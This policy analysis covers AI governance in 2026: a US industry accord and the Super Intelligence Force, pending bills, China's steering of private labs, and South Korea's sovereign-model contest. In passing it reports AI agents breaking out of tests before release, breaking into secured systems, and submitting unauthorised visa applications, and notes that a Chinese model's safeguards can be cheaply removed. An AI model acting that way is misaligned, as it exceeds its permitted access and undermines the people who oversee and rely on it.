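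Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The company whose warning reportedly set off the Fable 5 restriction is therefore not part of it. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

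The four layers closely resemble the system American public companies use to check their accounts, which has internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress backed that system with a law that created a board to inspect the outside auditors and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. The accord copies the structure but has no inspector of auditors and no penalty for a false report.

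### A task force with a February deadline

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Hindustan Times, its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority of its own. But several of its members run agencies with legal powers, so companies have good reason to take its requests seriously.

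The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber dangers, biological dangers and control of models. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its final recommendations must also cover civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

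Its most practical job, which Michael leads, is to build an incident-reporting system that should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such reports. Clayton cited an Anthropic case as a reason it might. Between May and August, the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests, MeriTalk reports. Clayton rejected the idea that a company could blame the agent, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said officials told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat.

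Reporting works best when a company can admit a small failure without giving an opponent something to use against it. For this reason, NASA collects American pilots' confidential safety reports, so that they do not go straight to the agency that could punish the pilots. The Force has made a poor start by that standard. Michael was the Pentagon's main negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic, and the Force's leaders began by warning companies that they would not tolerate late notification. They could still route reports through a body with no power to punish, such as CAISI, and reserve penalties for companies that hide problems.

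On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories and set deadlines for the accord. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date.

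The six companies took 65 days to agree on a timetable for promises they had already made, and the timetable leaves very little time for checking. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and hold its committee meeting a month later, when the auditor had barely started. The Force must send its recommendations to the president 12 days after that. By then it will know which companies have appointed people, but it will have hardly any evidence on whether their controls work.

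### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January 2027 they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they will need 67 votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House.

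The FRONTIER Act would do more than any other bill to replace voluntary cooperation with law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the summer. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to stop or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power over internal use matters because an agent can break out of a test before any customer has used it, as one did in July.

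The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This threshold is about five times the compute used for GPT-4, so the bill would exempt most small developers. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because as methods improve, a later model may do the same harm with less training.

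Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Her version would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have stopped them from adding new duties in several areas. She also wants developers to disclose when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. The bill could lose the Republican support it needs because of the dispute over state laws.

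Those state laws already require some of what federal officials are still discussing. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a limit of 72 hours. The federal government has no general incident-reporting rule for frontier models. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. This was only a request, but they will be able to issue subpoenas in January.

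Other members of Congress want to go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to switch it off. AI agents have already broken into secured systems, so which models the ban covered would depend heavily on how many of these criteria a model had to meet.

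AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own areas of responsibility. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to examine AI incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them, which could at least give lawmakers a shared account of the facts.

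### How much the government improvised

The Cairo Review argues that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the Fable 5 decision. A comparison of what each measure let officials do shows that much else that year was improvised too.

| Measure | What officials learn | What they can compel | How long it took | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | How unreleased models do on the government's own tests | Nothing | Varies with each model | Nobody needs to, because CAISI cannot block a release |
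| Supply-chain designation | Nothing new | Defence contractors must stop using the supplier | Three days from ultimatum to announcement | The supplier, in court |
| June order | What a model can do, from up to 30 days of access | Nothing | 60 days to design the scheme | A developer can decline to take part |
| Fable 5 restriction | Nothing new | The developer must limit access | Within weeks of the June order | The developer, with little chance of court review if export law applied |
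| September accord | Whatever companies choose to report | Nothing | 65 days to set the first dates | Nobody needs to |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents, once its reporting system exists | Nothing by itself | 120 days for recommendations | Nobody needs to |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Incidents and audit results | A halt to development, release or internal use | Not yet law | Presumably the developer, in court |

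The government learned most from measures it could not enforce and nothing from the two it could. It therefore had no reliable way to act on what its tests showed. An official who found a serious danger in a model could ask the company to wait, or could look for a power that Congress had created for another purpose. In 2026 officials looked at laws meant for wartime production, foreign suppliers and exports.

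Sometimes officials used no law at all. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and that the board said it did not intend to bring him back. According to their account, it reinstated him within a week after Trump and Vance pressed its directors. The case had little to do with AI safety, but it shows how much influence a president can have over a company the whole industry relies on, without making a decision anyone could challenge in court.

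Supporters of voluntary arrangements reply, with some good evidence, that statutes go out of date. The White House signed an order about two months after Mythos, and it can change the 30-day limit without asking Congress. The FRONTIER Act was only a few months old when Trahan decided it needed new provisions on AI systems that build their successors. A detailed law from 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots and barely covered agents that break into other companies.

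A flexible system improves only if the people who can change it get the information they need. Under most 2026 arrangements, companies decide how much to tell the government, and a lab with something embarrassing to hide has the least reason to volunteer it. The biggest changes came after incidents that were already public. Congress can also write a law that leaves room to adapt, by requiring companies to report incidents and letting an agency decide what counts as one. The FDA could authorise vaccines unusually quickly in 2020 because Congress had given it emergency powers years earlier.

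Ball's argument about delay also favours clear rules. A lab can plan for a 30-day review it knows is coming, but not for a sudden restriction after launch. If delay is as expensive as Ball says, the labs should be willing to accept a short, predictable review in return for protection against a repeat of Fable 5.

### What a coordinating government would need

A government that does not build models still needs people who understand them. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, and OpenAI planned to spend more than that on compute every two hours in 2026. CAISI's funding may have grown since, and testing a model costs far less than training one. Still, the gap helps explain why the June order gave so much responsibility to the NSA, which already had secure computers and skilled hackers.

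Civilian testers would be less likely to want to use a dangerous model themselves, and they could publish more of what they found. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would put the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, in charge of a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the same institute to write enforceable safety standards, with independent audits before release. Either plan would require many more staff, who could earn far more at the labs. Kupor's place on the Force could help with hiring, since his office oversees it across the federal government. The June order also expanded cybersecurity recruitment through the US Tech Force, a government programme for hiring technologists.

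Some Democrats would give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's. Clayton has also mentioned financial regulators as a model. American bank supervisors have a right to see a bank's books and can order it to stop an unsafe practice, without running the bank themselves. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would resemble these examiners, except that the companies could make them leave. A law could give such evaluators a right to stay, and let companies quickly appeal a halt to someone other than the official who ordered it.

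Trump has shown interest in another way of gaining influence, public ownership of shares in the labs. He raised the idea in early June, and the government had set a precedent in 2025 by taking a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Senator Marsha Blackburn has gone further with a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

Government shares in the labs would let taxpayers benefit if AI makes the labs extremely profitable, but they are an expensive way to gain oversight. In September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a 10% stake would cost about $140 billion, nearly five times the total of Operation Warp Speed's purchase orders. A minority shareholder has no automatic right to see safety tests or stop a training run, and owning shares would create the conflict of interest that Kalash warns about.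 Inspectors with legal access would cost far less and avoid that conflict.

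## China: state direction of competing companies

American officials spent much of 2026 looking for laws that would let them restrain an AI company. Chinese officials have far more power over private firms, and many people in Washington assume they use it to run a single national programme. Xi Jinping's language encourages this view. At a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, he called for full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to a *New York Times* report that the Greek news site Enikos summarised.

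Since 2023, developers in China have had to file generative AI models with the government before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these filings up to November 2025 and found that private companies had led both development and deployment throughout, with state bodies second. China Telecom had filed five models, China Mobile three and the computer maker Inspur seven. Some public institutes, such as Shanghai AI Lab, build general-purpose models, but more of them build narrow ones, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering.

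The Chinese state mostly doesn't build frontier models itself, but it strongly shapes the work of the companies that do. Yu (2026) calls this "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI*.

### The instruments and who holds them

| Instrument | Who decides | What it mainly steers |
|---|---|---|
| National plans, such as AI Plus | The State Council (China's cabinet) and ministries | Use |
| Investment funds | Central, provincial and city governments, each with their own funds | Capability |
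| Computing vouchers and local subsidies | Cities and provinces | Capability, and where companies settle |
| Computing centres | Ministries set targets; local governments, telecom operators and companies build | Capability |
| Registration before release | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices | Content |
| Procurement | Government bodies and state-owned companies | Use, and the choice of chips |
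| Controls on chips, travel and foreign deals | The commerce ministry, the state planning agency and other authorities | Who can obtain Chinese technology, and which chips labs can buy |

In August 2025, the State Council published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through the economy. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan gives labs customers but doesn't direct what they train. Adoption started slowly, and Qian found only five AI medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI development the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

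State investment funds buy shares in companies. Economists estimate that they put more than $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, Enikos reports. By comparison, private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. The newer national AI fund has $8.2 billion, according to RAND. State money also filled a gap left by foreign investors. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023.

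A computing voucher is a credit that a company can spend on renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (over $80 million) of them in July 2025. The city of Beijing offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, and Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory, is now building AI*, reports that it planned to add 50,000 petaflops of capacity in the second half of 2026. That would be about 2% of the national total in June, which was 2,180 exaflops. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 petaflops.)

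China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030, and its plan foresees 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in data centres and networks over five years (Exame, *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030*, 2026). That is about $107 billion a year, or roughly a seventh of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend in 2026. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. The two sums may overlap. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that officials expect the grid to take decades and want companies to draw computing power from it as easily as electricity. A working grid would let the state decide who gets computing power first in a shortage, which no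 American agency can do.

Registration mostly controls what models output. Under a national standard, developers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions, many of them political, and the model must decline at least 95% of those it should refuse. Review usually takes two to five months. But Qian notes that few developers file again when they update a model, so DeepSeek's V3 and its much more capable R1 share one entry. The system also leaves out models that companies use only internally, so an agent that broke out of a test before release, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not appear in it.

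The Chinese government now uses procurement to help domestic chip makers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. The Cairo Review notes that the current five-year plan also provides for the government to buy computing services and for a national system to monitor and allocate computing capacity.

### The hundred-model war

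After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so many Chinese companies built language models that the press called the competition the "hundred-model war". An institute under the science ministry counted 79 large models by May 2023. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, put the number at 238 by October. Regulators had registered 117 generative AI services for public use by March 2024 and 302 by the end of that year. Many of these were narrow products, so the number of teams that trained a large general model must be well below 302.

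Li complained that building one foundation model after another wasted the country's resources. His complaint was reasonable, but he also had his own model to sell and would have gained from fewer rivals.

Local governments made the duplication worse because each wanted an AI industry. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) describes price wars, poaching of staff and provinces that fund competing champions. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced funding for the same Beijing lab, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Cities also built computing centres before they had customers. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that local governments and companies had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and it cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. RAND also calls the allocation of chips to companies inefficient.

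In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The following month an official at the state planning agency promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. No lab closed as a result, but market pressure had already reduced the number of competitors. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and Alibaba responded by cutting one of its prices by 97%. Among the six start-ups that investors had called the "AI tigers", 01.AI stopped training very large models and Baichuan turned to medicine. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are still important developers, alongside Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

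Wang cites a much larger number of failures, with about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. The industry ministry counts only about 6,200 companies in the core AI industry, so most of the 80,000 probably never tried to train a model. Wang thinks the failures may show that industrial policy is working, since the state also put large sums into solar panels and electric cars before those industries became strong.

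The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether China needed so many attempts. Parallel attempts save money in Nelson's example only because the air force stops the bad ones early, and a city that owns shares in a local company has a reason to keep funding it even when the evidence no longer supports doing so. The system did produce some variety, though. Most of the frontier developers in Qian's data were working on particular commercial uses, while DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on general text models.

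### DeepSeek and the state

In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale in October 2022. Liang didn't need a government fund or outside investors, and he told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo rather than money. If the government had given all the country's chips to the companies it chose in 2017, DeepSeek would have had none.

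On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February he and other entrepreneurs met Xi. Qian's records show a rush to put AI services online about three months after R1, many of them presumably using DeepSeek's model. They also show a second rise in newly developed models about three months after that.

The attention also brought pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt ran into persistent technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run models. The state's push for independence from American suppliers had delayed one of China's best labs, but officials apparently did not insist on Huawei's chips for training after the attempt failed.

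DeepSeek took outside money in 2026. Its founder, Liang, led the first round himself, which secured his control (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that the national AI fund was close to investing in that round.

The second round, in November, was far larger than the fund itself. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports from company records that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a shared vehicle, at a valuation of about $92 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL put in the most, about 9.6% of the round each. State-controlled China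 Mobile contributed about 7.7%, which works out to roughly $1.2 billion for 1.3% of DeepSeek.

A 1.3% stake carries little voting power. It may still matter, because China Mobile also runs data centres and could become a large customer, and a lab will be slow to offend a state-backed shareholder. However, the round is weak evidence of a takeover, since the state invested late and bought a small share alongside a games company and a battery maker.

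### Tighter borders in 2026

The largest changes of 2026 were restrictions on what could leave China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. The authorities also reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the investigation.

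The state also restricted AI researchers' travel. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* reports that in March 2025 officials had only advised AI executives against visiting the United States. By May 2026, some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that the authorities decided whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. In September the rule was extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

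Officials then turned to the models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that the government had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies would need a licence to export, or could not export at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it would cover the core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

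- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations
- a size of at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or usage.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the second. The third is vague enough to cover almost any successful model, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify which one to use.

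The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would not cover technology already in the public domain, and that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that labs therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. They could also avoid the rule by designing models just under 2 trillion parameters. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared, so officials are collecting evidence before they settle the rule, which Washington rarely did with its 2026 measures.

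A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The licences would give officials a say over foreign sales, but a lab could still train a dangerous model and use it inside China without a licence. California's incident-reporting law does more to address that risk.

The state comes closest to allocating compute between labs through its control of chip purchases. Exame reports that early in 2026 the government authorised DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200, a capable chip that Washington had begun to let some Chinese companies buy. A few months later, Donald Trump claimed that Beijing was mostly refusing such purchases because it wanted China to develop its own chips, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Both accounts could be true if officials decide case by case, which would make a lab's research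 depend on permission from both Beijing and Washington.

### How far behind the labs are, and why

By late November 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of every Chinese lab, and that the gap could soon reach nine months. In September, Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. The index had recently changed its methods in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models, so not all of the difference is new.

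The gap is smaller for some dangerous skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American developer found Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release five months earlier. That lag gives defenders little time. Users can also remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

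Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep seeing China as about to catch up because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. China's official computing figures are a good example. The official total of 2,180 exaflops would equal about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision Chinese statistics normally use. The largest known Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk, or about as many as GPT-4 in 2023. At 40% of top speed, 5,800 H100s, less than 0.3% of the official total, could do that in 100 days.

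A government that put 5% of that capacity into one 100-day run could, on paper, do almost 19 times as much. One would expect to see something like this if China had the kind of centralised programme Aschenbrenner described. The calculation has limits, because outsiders may underestimate the newest models, and the national total includes idle machines and chips of many types in many places, which would be hard to join into one cluster. China may therefore be unable, as well as unwilling, to concentrate its compute.

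Chip controls probably explain most of the gap. They limit both the chips China can import and the equipment it needs to make good ones. Washington provided a rough test in the autumn of 2026, when it tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases soon afterwards. But American labs were making it harder to train on their models' answers at about the same time, so any slowdown can't be attributed to the rental rules alone.

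Chinese policy adds to the shortage when officials refuse chips that Washington would allow, or push a lab towards hardware that isn't ready. Chinese firms now hold 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to The Decoder. Having many suppliers also duplicates work. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026), from a state newspaper, celebrates more than ten chip makers that supported a small model by the company SenseTime on its first day. Each had to adapt its own software. This work is a reasonable way to build resilience because it may help if American supplies stop completely, but in the meantime it takes engineers away from building better models.

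### Why the state hasn't taken the labs over

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing holds back from taking over the labs because compulsion doesn't produce frontier research. The labs depend on young engineers, contact with researchers abroad and entrepreneurs who expect to get rich. A nationalised lab could have all the chips it needed and still fall behind if its best people left or its managers spent their time reporting to officials. In its documents, the government worries about pay, attracting talent and letting staff move between companies and institutes. DeepSeek is an example of what a takeover would put at risk, since Liang kept control and repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI.

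The travel rules fit this argument badly, because a government anxious to keep its researchers motivated would hesitate to restrict their families' holidays. The restrictions may also push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

The opposing view is that a formal takeover would add nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help them survive heavy losses. The Cairo Review partly agrees, writing that officials can already get much of what ownership would give them through licences, inspections, party organisations inside companies and control over computing power.

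This argument is convincing about the government's power to forbid, since it stopped a $2 billion sale by a company that had already left the country. It is less convincing about research, where officials have pressed labs more than they have commanded them. They wanted DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips, but accepted Nvidia's when that failed. Subsidies aren't evidence of direction either, because a government can keep a lab in business without choosing its experiments. The two explanations are compatible, because officials can respect the labs' incentives knowing that they could override them in an emergency.

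The government's aims and a leading lab's would conflict if the lab refused an order the government cared about, such as a demand for military work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved with the armed forces, so China may not yet have had a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, or may have settled it in private. A Chinese founder in Dario Amodei's position would have no comparable court in which to challenge the order.

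A serious accident, a war over Taiwan, or evidence that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold first could also bring harder control. The last of these is one reason a US national project might change China's behaviour. Even then, the Cairo Review expects officials to begin with stricter licences, compulsory access and control over who gets computing power. It thinks the more likely danger is that each new rule would make labs slightly slower and less attractive to work for. Because no single decision would end the independence that made the labs useful, officials might notice the loss only when the models stopped improving.

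## South Korea's contest and publicly funded models

Unlike China, most countries have no strong AI labs for officials to steer, so testing agreements and release rules would give their governments little influence. They can rent American models, download Chinese ones, or pay a domestic developer to build one. South Korea paid several companies to compete against each other, and by late 2026 it was preparing to spend more than 20 times as much on a pooled project.

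### How the contest worked

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025 to develop a sovereign foundation model, a large general-purpose model that Korean companies could train and run without relying on foreign suppliers. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. That target rises whenever an American lab releases a better model, so a team could improve for a year and still end up further from it.

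Fifteen groups applied. The ministry narrowed them to ten based on their written plans, then chose five after presentations that August. Each was a consortium in which a lead company worked with universities, smaller AI firms and likely customers. The government's most valuable help was access to chips, but it also bought some training data for all the teams and gave each about 3 billion won (a little over $2 million) a year to prepare its own data.

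| Date | Who left | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ten applicants, including Kakao and KT | Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| Early 2026 | Nobody | The same three, joined by the start-up Motif Technologies |
| August 2026 | Motif | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2027 (planned) | One more team | Two finalists |

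Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) puts public spending by September 2026 at about 200 billion won, or roughly $150 million. OpenAI planned to spend that much on compute about every 26 hours. The models cost more than the state paid because the companies also put in their own money.

The government increased its chip support from about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). A six-month training run on 1,000 B200s at 40% of their top speed would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

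### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry required contestants to train their models from scratch, starting with untrained weights instead of another lab's. They could still use another lab's published design and software.

Around New Year the head of another start-up accused Upstage of copying a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. Naver Cloud, however, had used the part of Alibaba's Qwen model that interprets images, including its weights. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry considered Naver's entry a fine-tuned version of foreign models and dropped it.

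Alibaba could not have taken back weights that Naver had already downloaded, so borrowing them did not give Alibaba control over Naver's model. The better reason for requiring teams to train every part of a model themselves is that their engineers learn how to replace one. But this meant the state was paying teams to recreate something they could get free. The rule also does not guarantee that the models will fail independently, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers.

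The ministry had planned to keep four teams after the first round. With only three left, it opened a new round to add a fourth and let eliminated companies apply. Naver, NC AI, Kakao and KT all declined, and Motif became the fourth team. An industry insider cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) said many companies saw little return for the risk.

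### The best test score loses

Six months later Motif had the strongest model in the contest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the ministry eliminated the company. Motif 3 scored 47, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from outside the United States and China.

The index counted for 25 of 100 points, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026). A Korean agency's tests counted for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. If the ministry scaled the index down proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4 points. The best and worst user ratings were 5 points apart, enough to cancel that lead.

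The ministry did not publish the full rankings, but other figures show that the result was close. The four teams averaged 68.9 points. SK Telecom got 70.6 and Upstage 69.9, with LG third, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. Motif must therefore have scored between about 65 and 67.5, at most five and a half points behind the winner. A different group of users or experts might have kept Motif in the contest.

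Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry rejected the objection in September. Its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, had said Motif showed outstanding technology but did less well on usability and applicability.

A government that wants people to use a model has good reason to measure usability. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted it measured with figures that others could reproduce, such as response time and running cost. Such figures would have given Motif something definite to dispute. Lee also warned that giving a foreign index too much weight would steer the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. In early October, the ministry was still discussing the criteria for the next round with the remaining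 teams, although the round had already begun.

### How far the models are from the frontier

By 2 December 2026, Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored highest among the Korean models. Motif did not appear in the ranking.

SK Telecom's A.X K2 fell from 35 to 9 because Artificial Analysis had replaced its tests. The Korean models had not become worse since August. A score on an index like this isn't a percentage of the frontier's ability, so it can't show exactly how close Korea came to its 95% target, but it does suggest that the teams were a long way short.

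LG's own results look much better. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that the new version of LG's contest model scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, up from 16.9 for the previous version and almost level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 74.9. A jump that large in eight weeks may reflect a real improvement, or training aimed at that kind of test. LG also chose DeepSeek's lightweight model for the comparison, not its best one.

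Researchers at Seoul National University tested AI models' Korean-language ability with 9,396 questions, and foreign models came first in all seven categories, according to 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. The best foreign model led by less than 4 percentage points in basic science and by almost 24 in common sense and context. The Korean models in the study were older than the contest's, so the gap may have narrowed since. The study still weakens the idea that a country needs its own model to get good service in its own language.

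### What the contest did for diversity

Because of the contest, several Korean teams trained very large models in the same year. They pursued different uses. LG focused on industry, while Upstage worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, and planned to put its model into the web portal Daum. But the contest was designed to reduce this variety, and every team had to satisfy the same judges.

Nelson's case for pursuing several designs in parallel, which also supported Operation Warp Speed's choice of vaccines, depends on stopping weak designs before they become expensive. The Korean judges eliminated Motif's model, which had the highest international score. They may have been right about its usefulness, but South Korea will learn less about how Motif's methods work at a larger scale if the company can't afford the chips.

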